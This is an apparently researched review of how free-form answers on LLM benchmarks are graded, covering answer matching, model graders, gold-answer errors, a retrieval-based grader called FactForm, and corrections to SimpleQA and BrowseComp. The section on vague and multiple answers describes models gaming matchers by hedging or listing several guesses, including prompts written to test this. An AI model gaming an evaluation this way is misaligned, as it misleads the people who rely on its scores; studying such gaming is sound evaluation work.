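The multiple-choice figure compares whether the model picked the right option with whether it gave the right answer in a separate free-form response. It doesn't measure mistakes in reading the option letters. Some disagreement would appear even between two free-form attempts, since a model can solve a problem once and fail the next time. But that kind of chance should produce disagreements in both directions, and 85% of the disagreements were on questions the model got right only with options.

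Math-Verify is also an imperfect standard. It rejected some correct answers in earlier tests, so a matcher that correctly accepted those answers would agree with Math-Verify less often.

Most free-form questions have no symbolic checker, so the researchers also graded answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond by hand. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B each answered 200 of the 800 MMLU-Pro questions and all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. Two of the researchers independently compared the responses with the gold answers, using web searches and calculators. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response and about five minutes on the four responses to each GPQA-Diamond question.

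On both benchmarks, recent DeepSeek and Llama models given the gold answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Qwen3-4B, which can run on an ordinary laptop, came close. Graders without a gold answer all did worse, mostly because they accepted wrong answers. Such mistakes made up more than 80% of errors for the strongest of them, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Chandak and colleagues suggest that these graders often accept a response that looks right without working through the problem.

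The human graders had nearly the same instructions as the matchers. They could mark a response correct only if it included everything in the gold answer, and they allowed the same 1% error on numbers. The result is strong evidence that a matcher can replace a person for this comparison, but a wrong gold answer would mislead both in the same way.

### Cost and choice of matcher

Evaluating 17 models by answer matching cost no more than evaluating them by multiple choice when DeepSeek V3 did the grading, and using Llama 4 Scout could make it cheaper. Matching needs a second model, but this adds only a short step. Most of the cost comes from the tested models' own responses, and all 17 wrote longer ones when they had options to check their results against. This comparison applies to models that write out their reasoning, since multiple choice costs far less when a program only reads the probabilities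 of the answer letters.

Chandak and colleagues tried three matchers and found that the choice made no significant difference to the ranking. The rankings from Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek V3 differed slightly more than those from DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Scout. The researchers also found no sign that a matcher favoured its own answers. They still advise using one fixed matcher for a benchmark. A model with downloadable weights is the safer choice, because a company can withdraw a model that it offers only through its own servers.

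### What the study left out

These results are limited to questions with one correct answer, apart from rewordings, because the researchers had removed all others. If the gold answer to such a question is right, coverage is 100%, and the matcher only has to handle differences in wording.

Chandak and colleagues show that a matcher can recognise nearly all rewordings of a gold answer, but their study provides no evidence about correct answers missing from the gold list. They acknowledge that their results do not apply to questions with several correct answers unless the benchmark lists as many of those answers as possible.

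It would be a mistake to quote a pi of 0.97 as the accuracy of model grading on a benchmark with incomplete gold lists.

### False rejections on medical images

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) found that a strong model grader could still reject correct answers. The study tested five models on questions about medical images. GPT-5 mini graded the responses and was given the image, the question and the gold answer. The study used a model grader partly because string rules would reject "the cardiac silhouette is enlarged" when the gold answer is "heart".

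To check the grader, one of the researchers labelled 200 free-form answers without seeing its grades. Half came from SLAKE, a set of questions about X-rays and other scans, and half from PATH-VQA, which covers pathology images. In each half, the grader had accepted 50 answers and rejected 50. Its grades matched the researcher's labels on 96.5% of the 200 answers, and six of its seven errors were rejections of correct answers.

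The effect on a benchmark score depends on how many answers the grader rejects in total. On SLAKE, the grader accepted 56.66% of free-form answers. The annotator agreed with all 50 of the sampled acceptances and overturned 3 of the 50 rejections, or 6%. Human grading would therefore have given about

0.5666 × 1.00 + 0.4334 × 0.06 = 0.5926

or 59.3%, which is 2.6 points higher. On PATH-VQA, the grader accepted only 17.95% of the answers. The annotator overturned one acceptance and again 3 of the 50 rejections, so the estimate is

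0.1795 × 0.98 + 0.8205 × 0.06 = 0.2251

or 22.5%, which is 4.6 points higher. By these estimates, the grader gave credit for about 96% of the correct answers on SLAKE but only 78% on PATH-VQA. The rate of wrongly rejected answers among all rejections was the same, but PATH-VQA had far more rejections and far fewer correct answers.

The size of the gain is uncertain because each estimate depends on three overturned rejections. A 95% interval for 3 out of 50 runs from 1.3% to 16.5%, which would put the gain at under 1 to about 7 points on SLAKE and under 1 to about 13 points on PATH-VQA. The annotator was also not a clinician.

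The same grader made almost no errors on closed questions, which offered options, asked for yes or no, or had a short answer from a limited range. A string rule agreed with the grader on 97.9% of the 128,613 answers to these questions. The annotator checked 150 of the 2,682 disagreements and sided with the grader in 91.3%. If the same share holds for all the disagreements, the grader's error rate is about 0.18%. This estimate assumes that the grader and the rule were both right whenever they agreed, but even a much higher rate would be far below the 22% of correct answers that the grader apparently failed to credit on PATH-VQA.

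Even the direction of the errors depends on the grader. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had two other models grade the same 200 free-form answers with the same instructions:

| Grader | Agreement with the annotator | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.5% | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.0% | 1 | 15 |

GPT-5 mini accepted 50% of these answers and Gemini 3 Flash 59.5%, compared with the annotator's 52.5%. Benchmark scores for identical answers could therefore differ by several points depending on the grader. Running GPT-5 mini again with the same instructions reversed 5.5% of its verdicts, about as many as rewording the instructions did. Small score gaps between models could come from this variation, though some of it averages out over thousands of questions.

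### How good the gold answer has to be

A matcher relies on the gold answer, so a bad gold answer can undo the matcher's advantage. A benchmark without human-written answers might have a language model write them. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how the quality of the gold answer affects a model grader on business and finance questions. Qwen 2.5 7B with better gold answers agreed with human annotators more closely than the much stronger GPT-4o did with gold answers written by a language model.

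They also found that graders struggle on questions they can't answer themselves, and that a high average agreement can hide this. As an invented example, suppose a grader can answer 80% of a benchmark's questions. It agrees with people on 95% of the responses to those questions and on 60% of the responses to the rest. Overall agreement is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 88%. On a harder benchmark where it can answer only 40% of the questions, agreement would fall to 74%. The problem would be worst on benchmarks made to challenge the newest models, because the grader is likely to find those questions hard too.

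If the grader writes its own reference answers, they will tend to be wrong on the questions where it needs help. Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving it a correct answer written by a person. Even then, a grader instructed to trust every gold answer, like MixEval's GPT-3.5 parser, would repeat any mistake in the answer it was given.

### Vague answers and several answers at once

A model could also try to match the gold answer by listing several guesses. Asked for Beijing's former name, it might write "Peking, Edo or Canton", which includes everything in the gold answer. The matching prompt allows additional answers only if they are correct, but it also forbids assessing correctness, so it is unclear how the matcher should treat the two wrong names.

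Suppose a model gives its best guess a 40% chance of being right and its next guess 25%. Giving only the best guess earns an expected score of 40%. Giving both would earn 65% if the matcher accepted every list that contained the gold answer. The model gains by listing both as long as the matcher accepts more than 40/65, or about 62%, of such lists. A matcher that rejects only a few of them would therefore reward models for listing several answers, especially if developers used its grades in training.

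Language models already list several answers in a row in case one is correct, even without instructions to cheat. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) classifies this as one of five types of overlong response.

Chandak and colleagues did not test responses that were vague or gave several answers, and they acknowledge that people will optimise for any widely used evaluation. They cite early evidence that newer models are harder to manipulate, but expect that catching cheating may require stronger matchers. Until then, they suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, since a model that did well only under answer matching would be suspicious.

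A 2024 study by Thakur and colleagues suggests that vague answers are harder to catch than overlong lists. When grading wrong answers to questions such as which five monarchs belonged to the House of Tudor, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 90% of those that named too many people or things, but only 34% of those that gave just part of the required detail, such as "Edward" for Edward VI. The sample contained few answers with too many names, so the 90% is a rough estimate.

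*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection by having GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond under four prompts. The ordinary prompt asked for a concise answer of three or four sentences, and another asked for 10 to 15 sentences. A "strategic" prompt told the model to stay vague and to consider several answers when unsure. A "forward" prompt told it to present the most correct option early and the most incorrect one later, as if both were right. Four models then graded the responses, either as match or no match, or with partial credit from 0 to 1.

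The researchers report that the three manipulations lowered average scores in nearly every case. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, the smallest matcher, which gave perfect scores to some sets of GPQA-Diamond answers. The researchers' detailed results for the strategic prompt on GPQA-Diamond are more mixed. With yes-or-no grading, the average rose in 5 of 16 comparisons, and Gemma was the matcher in three of them. With partial credit, it rose in 7 of 16, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers in all seven. Most of these gains were small.

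The strategic version also improved fewer marks under yes-or-no grading. It turned a fail into a pass on at most 9.4% of questions, whereas under partial credit it raised the mark on 13% to 49%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a rise of 0.1 counts as a success under partial credit. But partial credit does give a vague answer more ways to gain marks.

Models given the strategic prompt were told that they didn't need to be accurate, so many responses may have left out the answer. Lower scores therefore don't prove that the matchers detected the trick. In Khatore and colleagues' example, the ordinary response gives a lithium ion's wavelengths as one-ninth of hydrogen's. The strategic response describes them only as shorter, often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number. A matcher would be right to reject the strategic response, but that wouldn't show how it grades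 a response that gives both the correct factor and a wrong one.

The forward prompt comes closer to that case, although the model still had to identify the correct option itself. The matchers also used a shorter prompt than Chandak and colleagues did. It called them strict graders and did not mention additional answers, so the results may not carry over to the longer prompt. All the manipulations were fixed instructions, and a model trained for many rounds against one matcher could find weaknesses that they did not expose.

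## How to grade correct answers that the gold list lacks

A model grader that relies only on the gold list should reject "Jicheng" if the list has only "Peking". Feng and colleagues counted the errors a language model made when it graded 624 answers, already labelled by people, against the gold lists. The model accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly where the lists were incomplete.

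Graders scored correct answers that didn't fit the gold list more accurately when they also saw facts from an outside source. On 26 such answers, graders that saw only the list gave average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1, while graders that also saw the outside facts gave averages between 0.65 and 0.78.

A grader can look up facts to credit correct answers that the gold list lacks. Benchmark makers can also have people judge unlisted answers and add the correct ones to the list, or write questions that have only one correct answer.

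### Labels that follow the gold list

To test a grader on correct answers missing from the gold list, researchers need labels that don't depend on the list, but many human labels do. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduces EVOUNA, a dataset of answers from five systems, including GPT-4 and Bing Chat, to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. It excludes questions whose answers change over time and questions with badly malformed gold answers, leaving 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, with 24,790 answers in all.

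Annotators then marked each answer right or wrong according to the question and its gold answers. This fixed most errors caused by differences in wording. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 scored 61.8% when a program looked for a gold answer inside the response, and 78.8% with the human labels. But the annotators had to follow the gold list even when it was factually wrong. For example, the gold answer to whether Star Wars was a book or a film first is "film", although the novel came out in 1976, a year before the film.

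The labels can also miss correct answers that give a different level of detail from the gold answer. For a question about where the greasers live in the novel *The Outsiders*, the gold answer is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". ChatGPT answered that they live on the East Side of town, which is true, but EVOUNA marks it incorrect.

Feng and colleagues had two people relabel a sample of EVOUNA answers. They saw only the question and the answer, and looked up the facts themselves. By weighted estimate, about 30% of the sampled answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA were factually correct, and 4.4% of those labeled correct were factually wrong.

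The two kinds of error partly cancel in an average score. Suppose EVOUNA marks 80% of a system's answers correct and these rates apply. About 6% of all the answers are correct but marked wrong, and about 3.5% are wrong but marked correct, so the true accuracy is about 82.5%. The score is only about 2.5 points too low, even though nearly 10% of the labels are wrong.

### How FactForm grades an answer

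Feng and colleagues designed a grader called FactForm that accepts any answer matching the gold list and looks up facts for the rest. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads the question and writes up to three search queries for Wikipedia.
2. A program collects about 4,000 characters of text from the top results.
3. The language model condenses this text into a note of at most six sentences, or reports that the text doesn't settle the question.
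4. The language model receives the question, the gold list, the note and the answer, and fills in a form with a fixed set of options.
5. A program converts the completed form into a score from 0 to 1.

The grader doesn't use the tested model's answer in the first three steps. If it searched for "Jicheng Beijing", it might find a page that repeats the model's mistake or seems to support it. A search based on the question alone can't favour one answer, and the grader can use the same note for every model that answers the question.

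The form first asks whether the response commits to one answer. If it does, the next field compares that answer with the gold list, ignoring the note. The grader consults the note only if the answer doesn't match, and its own knowledge only if the answer differs from the list and the note doesn't settle the matter. The program assigns these scores:

| What the form records | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
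| Several candidate answers, with no choice between them | 0.25 |
| Same as a gold answer, or more specific and consistent with it | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less precise than the gold answers, note silent | 0.85 |
| Only some of the requested items, note silent | 0.6 |
| Different answer, note silent, grader believes it is correct | 0.75 |
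| Different answer, note silent, grader is unsure | 0.5 |
| Different answer, note silent, grader believes it is wrong | 0 |

A last field records whether the response makes a false statement about the thing the question asks. If so, the program multiplies the score by 0.25. The grader also estimates the probability h that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. With B as the score from the form, the final score is

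s = 0.9B + 0.1h

Suppose the gold list has only "Peking", a model answers "Jicheng" and h is 0.95. If the note lists Jicheng among the city's old names, B is 1 and the final score is 0.995. If the note doesn't mention Jicheng but the grader judges the answer correct, B is 0.75 and the final score is 0.77. A grader that followed the gold list strictly would give 0 in both cases.

A response that lists several guesses, such as "Peking, Edo or Canton", gets 0.25 before the small adjustment for h. This rule gives too little credit to many correct answers, because the annotators judged 69% of the answers in that category to be correct.

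### Results on new answers

The designers had used the 624 earlier answers to develop FactForm, so they stopped changing it and tested it on 998 new answers from EVOUNA. They sampled about 50 answers for each combination of dataset, system and EVOUNA label. All the graders scored the answers before anyone labelled them.

People then labelled 400 of the 998 answers. They labelled all 167 for which FactForm's grade differed from that of at least one of three model graders given only the gold list, plus 233 chosen at random from the rest. The researchers weighted the results to represent all 998. After excluding responses that gave no answer or that nobody could judge, they had 272 correct and 112 incorrect answers.

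In the next table, false rejection is 1 minus the average score of correct answers, and false acceptance is the average score of incorrect answers. Balanced error is the mean of the two. The last column is the AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one, counting ties as half.

| Grader | False rejection | False acceptance | Balanced error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
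| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.985 |
| Model grader, right or wrong | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 | 0.894 |
| Model grader, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.930 |
| Gold answer inside response | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.416 | 0.584 |

FactForm's balanced error was 0.035 lower than that of the best grader without outside facts (95% interval 0.019 to 0.050). For example, it correctly accepted "Columbus" as the largest city in Ohio, although the gold list has Cleveland, which was once the largest.

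Retrieval explains only part of the gain. Without the note, FactForm's balanced error was 0.087, still below 0.112, probably because the form lets the grader use its own knowledge when an answer isn't on the list. Giving the note to the right-or-wrong grader reduced its false rejections only from 0.198 to 0.184. A grader seems to need both the evidence and clear instructions for using it.

### More correct answers, and more wrong ones

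FactForm rejected far fewer correct answers than the right-or-wrong grader, but it gave wrong answers almost three times as much credit. One wrong answer put a gale at force 9 on the Beaufort scale, but the gold answer is 8. The note described gales as covering forces 8 and 9, so FactForm scored the answer 0.98.

Which grader makes fewer errors in total depends on how often the tested model is right. If p is the model's true accuracy, the average error per answer is

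0.082p + 0.073(1 − p) for FactForm

0.198p + 0.027(1 − p) for the right-or-wrong grader

The two graders are equally accurate when the model is right about 28% of the time. For a model that is right 80% of the time, FactForm would give a score of 74.9% and the other grader 64.7%. For a model that is right 20% of the time, FactForm would give 24.2% and the other grader 18.2%, so the other grader's score would be closer to the true one. The stricter grader could therefore be better for a very hard benchmark, on which most answers are wrong.

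These figures probably overstate FactForm's advantage on an ordinary benchmark. EVOUNA marks half of the sampled answers incorrect, so the gold list misses an unusually large share of the correct answers, about 22%. For the system in the earlier example, which EVOUNA marks right 80% of the time, the share would be about 7%, and a grader that relies on the list would reject fewer correct answers. On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the right-or-wrong grader had a lower balanced error than FactForm, 0.192 compared with 0.244.

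The result also depends on the model that fills in the form, which was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the main test. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071 on the 285 labelled answers that all the model graders scored, compared with 0.050 to 0.051 for the graders without outside facts. The difference could be due to chance, and Terra had declined to score many of the harder answers under the other graders' prompts. Still, this comparison provides no evidence that FactForm has a lower balanced error with a different model.

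The two annotators agreed well on the random answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85) but only moderately on the 167 disputed ones (0.50), where the human labels matter most. A third person settled the disagreements, and FactForm kept its lead whichever annotator the researchers followed. All the questions were short, factual and in English, and Wikipedia was the only source. On topics that Wikipedia covers poorly, the grader would more often have to rely on its own knowledge.

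### Choosing a confidence rule with faulty labels

Besides lowering a score, faulty labels can affect how developers adjust a system's stated confidence. Feng and colleagues studied systems that state how confident they are in each answer and withhold answers below some threshold. Stated confidence is often too high or too low, so developers may adjust it. They use one set of labelled answers to fit rules that convert stated confidence into a better estimate, then keep the rule that does best on other labelled answers.

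The usual measure for this comparison is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the label:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of answers, pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

A wrong label can reverse the comparison. For one answer in the study, the system's stated confidence was 1.00, and an adjusted rule lowered it to 0.72. The answer was correct, but exact match marked it wrong, which made the lower confidence look better.

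| Label | Squared gap, adjusted rule | Squared gap, stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match: 0 | 0.72² = 0.5184 | 1.00² = 1 | −0.4816 |
| Human: 1 | 0.28² = 0.0784 | 0² = 0 | +0.0784 |

The adjusted rule looks much better with the exact-match label, but is slightly worse with the human label. The incorrect exact-match label moved the difference by −0.4816 − 0.0784 = −0.56.

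The size of this shift follows from a short piece of algebra. For two rules a and b and any label y,

(pₐ − y)² − (p_b − y)² = pₐ² − p_b² − 2y(pₐ − p_b)

Only the last term contains the label. If a grader gives the score s when the true label is Y, the difference between the rules therefore changes by

−2(pₐ − p_b)(s − Y)

For the answer above, this is −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1) = −0.56, as before. The shift on a whole test is the average of this quantity over all the answers. An error has no effect if both rules give the answer the same confidence. Otherwise, marking a correct answer wrong favours the rule that gave it lower confidence. Nearly all of exact match's errors are correct answers marked wrong, so their effects add up whenever one rule consistently gives lower confidence to the answers that exact match rejects.

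In a pilot study, two language models answered 300 questions from three datasets. The researchers used exact-match labels to fit and choose among rules for estimating the probability that an answer is correct, then compared the chosen rules with the models' stated confidence on 141 other answers. The chosen rules were better by 0.239 Brier points when scored with exact-match labels, but worse by 0.103 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) when scored with human labels on the same answers.

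A system using the chosen rules would have withheld many correct answers. At a threshold of 0.8, it would have given 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than a system using stated confidence, but only 7.8 fewer wrong ones.

The effect was much weaker when the researchers repeated the procedure with 255 new questions. The chosen rule still looked 0.121 points better by exact match, but by human labels it was only 0.017 worse, with an interval from 0.031 better to 0.060 worse. Exact match clearly distorted the comparison both times, but only the pilot provides firm evidence that this led to a worse choice.

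There is also no good evidence yet that FactForm leads to better choices. In both of these studies, it selected the rule that ranked highest under human labels, but its designers had used those answers to develop it. On the 998 new EVOUNA answers, FactForm and six of the eight other graders selected the same rule, which was slightly worse than the best one. The other two graders, exact match and token F1, selected a clearly worse rule.

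### Questions written to have one answer

Benchmark makers can avoid much of this work by asking questions that leave less room for a second correct answer. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, follows this approach (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Its question writers had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where", because a question about where Barack and Michelle Obama met could have the answer "Chicago" or the name of a law firm. They also had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when".

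Answers must not change over time. A question about a character's partner in a television series, for example, has to name the season. Later benchmarks have similar rules. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) limits one of its tests to facts that are permanent or tied to a stated date, such as who was US president in 1995. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), which tests web searches about Korea, requires a single short answer that stays the same.

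SimpleQA includes a question only if a second person, who hadn't seen the first person's answer, gave the same answer. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions, and a model grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. The grader was mistaken in 15 cases, and the third person had answered carelessly or incompletely in 13. The other 28 were due to faults in the benchmark, so its estimated error rate is about 3%.

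Some of these faults arose because a question had a second correct answer. One question asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on display at the Pacific National Exhibition, and it was there in both 2014 and 2015. Others came from ambiguous questions or from reputable sources that disagreed. The true error rate could be higher, since three people who rely on the same mistaken web page will agree on a wrong answer.

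A model can easily grade responses against a single short gold answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two. But this check can't detect a gold answer that is wrong or incomplete.

The rules also change what a benchmark measures. They would exclude the question "What was the city of Beijing previously known as?" A writer could instead ask what the Liao dynasty named the city in 938 ("Nanjing"). That question is easier to grade, but it tests a more obscure fact, and a model gets no credit for knowing three other old names for Beijing. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether models that do well on short questions also make few errors in long answers.

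### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

After finding problems in SimpleQA, Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced its 4,326 questions to 1,000 to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They made most of the cuts for reasons other than wrong answers. For instance, SimpleQA had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and the researchers also removed questions sourced from websites that restrict use by AI companies.

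These cuts left 1,218 questions. The researchers then compared the gold answers with SimpleQA's sources and with answers from models that could search the web. They corrected some gold answers and removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. They also removed 44 questions with numerical answers because the sources differed from the gold answer by more than 5%.

The 145 removed questions are about 12% of the 1,218, four times SimpleQA's own estimate of its error rate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because when Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. This preference probably raised the share of questions with wrong gold answers, as may have happened with MixEval-Hard. SimpleQA's makers had created a similar risk by keeping a question only if at least one of four model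 answers was wrong.

The original grading instructions required numerical answers to be correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer. Haas and colleagues instead added an acceptable range to each numerical gold answer where approximation made sense. Small counts still had to be exact, but most medium-sized quantities could be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%. For example, the gold answer for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 is 8,282, with an acceptable range of 8,199 to 8,365, so 8,333 is now graded as correct.

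A wide range can let in wrong answers. For example, one question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The gold answer is 2,111,578, but the range accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. This keeps a response that was off by 46 visitors from being marked wrong, but it would also accept one that was off by 100,000.

These repairs raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study. SimpleQA's main score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions a model gets right and the percentage it gets right among those it tries to answer. Removing doubtful questions raised Gemini's score from 54.0 to 56.5, and adding the ranges raised it to 58.4. The researchers then dropped 73 easy questions to keep the benchmark difficult, which lowered the score to 55.6. This is almost the same as the 55.1 it got on the original SimpleQA, so comparing only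 those two scores would hide the effect of the repairs.

Other models' scores changed more. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower on the new version than on the old one, and o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were used to pick difficult questions, which may have lowered the scores of GPT-4o and the two Claude models, close relatives of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The drops therefore don't necessarily show that the old gold answers favoured these three models.

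### Second answers in BrowseComp

A question is harder to restrict to one answer when it describes its subject only through clues. BrowseComp, another OpenAI benchmark, has 1,266 questions of this kind. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that people wrote them to be hard to solve but to have short answers that are easy to check. The writer of such a question can easily check that the intended answer fits every clue, but would have to check every other candidate to be sure that nothing else fits.

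One question asks for an actor who went to a school founded in the 1940s, and gives ranges for several dates, including the actor's birth, marriage and father's birth. The gold answer is Rishi Kapoor. In *Bathys*, a report on two search agents, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that Matthew Modine also fits. He studied at the Stella Adler Studio of Acting, founded in 1949, and the question doesn't specify the kind of school.

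They list eight BrowseComp questions for which they accepted an answer that differs from the gold answer. Most differed only in wording, such as "Masato Kato" where the gold answer misspells the name as "Masata Kato". Only the question about the actor had a different correct answer. They found these cases while grading, so the list is not a full check of the benchmark.

*FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found more errors through a more systematic search of 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp in which models search a fixed set of documents. Its method splits each question into separate requirements, and a language model then looks for evidence that each candidate answer meets each requirement. If two different candidates meet all of them, the question may have two correct answers. If the gold answer fails a requirement, the question may be faulty. People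 reviewed the suspicious cases and confirmed 10 errors.

That is 5% of the sample, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 9%. It may be an underestimate, because the method can find a second answer only if a model proposes it. One question asked for the previous team of a professional video-game player who had been on three, so Zhao and colleagues added the two missing teams to the gold list.

BrowseComp-Plus had already gone through one round of corrections. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) reports that some BrowseComp questions had several valid answers and that one confused two people with the same name. The benchmark also excludes 42 questions that required distances from Google Maps, because a fixed set of documents would seldom contain those distances.

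Adding answers in this way can make comparisons unfair, because a team that checks only its own model's answers will mainly find the omissions that hurt its own score. A rival model that answered "Matthew Modine" could still get no credit in another team's test. Eight questions out of 1,266 could change a score by at most 0.6 points, but the effect could be larger on a benchmark with less complete lists. To keep scores comparable, a benchmark's makers need to publish each correction and rescore all the models.

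### Filtering existing questions

Researchers can also filter an existing benchmark for questions with a single answer. Chandak and colleagues did this when they turned multiple-choice questions into free-form ones, and they report that filtering removed more than half of the questions. The people who checked their sample of MMLU-Pro questions rejected only 38%, so the larger figure presumably includes questions removed earlier.

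The remaining questions were more often about science, technology, engineering and mathematics, because questions in those subjects more often have a unique answer. This shift can change a score even if the grading is perfect. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are about science and half are about other subjects, and a model gets 80% of the science questions and 60% of the others right, for a total of 70%. If the filter keeps 60% of the science questions and 30% of the others, science makes up two-thirds of the new benchmark and the model's score rises to 73.3%.

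Reporting each subject separately, or weighting the subjects as in the original benchmark, would remove this effect. But the filter would still remove questions with several good answers within each subject, and weighting cannot show how a model would have done on those. Chandak and colleagues think it is more worthwhile to write more specific questions or list several gold answers than to write harder wrong options for multiple choice.

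### Comparing the three repairs

The three approaches fail in different places:

| | Looking up facts during grading | Adding judged answers to the list | Restricting the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it repairs | Unlisted answers that the source supports, even from a new model | Unlisted answers that people have seen, and known errors in the gold answers | Most chances for a second correct answer |
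| What it costs | More computing, and some wrong answers that get credit | Human checks for each new model, and new scores for the old ones | Discarded questions and a different mix of subjects |
| What it leaves unmeasured | Answers on which the source is silent or out of date | Correct answers that only a later model gives | How well models handle questions with many good answers |

Computing is the smallest of these costs. FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer with two runs, compared with $0.0008 for a grader given only the gold list. On a benchmark of 4,000 questions, that comes to about $14 per model instead of $3.

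Adding judged answers takes more work, but a grader that looks up facts can show people which answers to check first. In the EVOUNA test, FactForm disagreed on 167 of the 998 answers with at least one grader that relied on the gold list. The two annotators reported averaging 1.0 and 1.7 minutes per answer. At that pace, one person could check all 167 in three to five hours, though disputed answers may take longer than average. The checker could then add any missing correct answers to the gold list, which would help in grading later models too.

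Aliases from a database could first fill in names missing from the gold list, and answer matching would handle most rewordings. People would still need to check a random sample of the answers the graders agreed on, because the graders can all make the same mistake. The labels from that sample could also be used to correct the final score statistically.

These methods don't help with a request such as "How should I organize my desk?", which needs written grading guidance like the UK AI Security Institute's. A benchmark that leaves out such requests can accurately measure how well a model answers short factual questions, but its score shouldn't be used to judge how well the model answers open ones.
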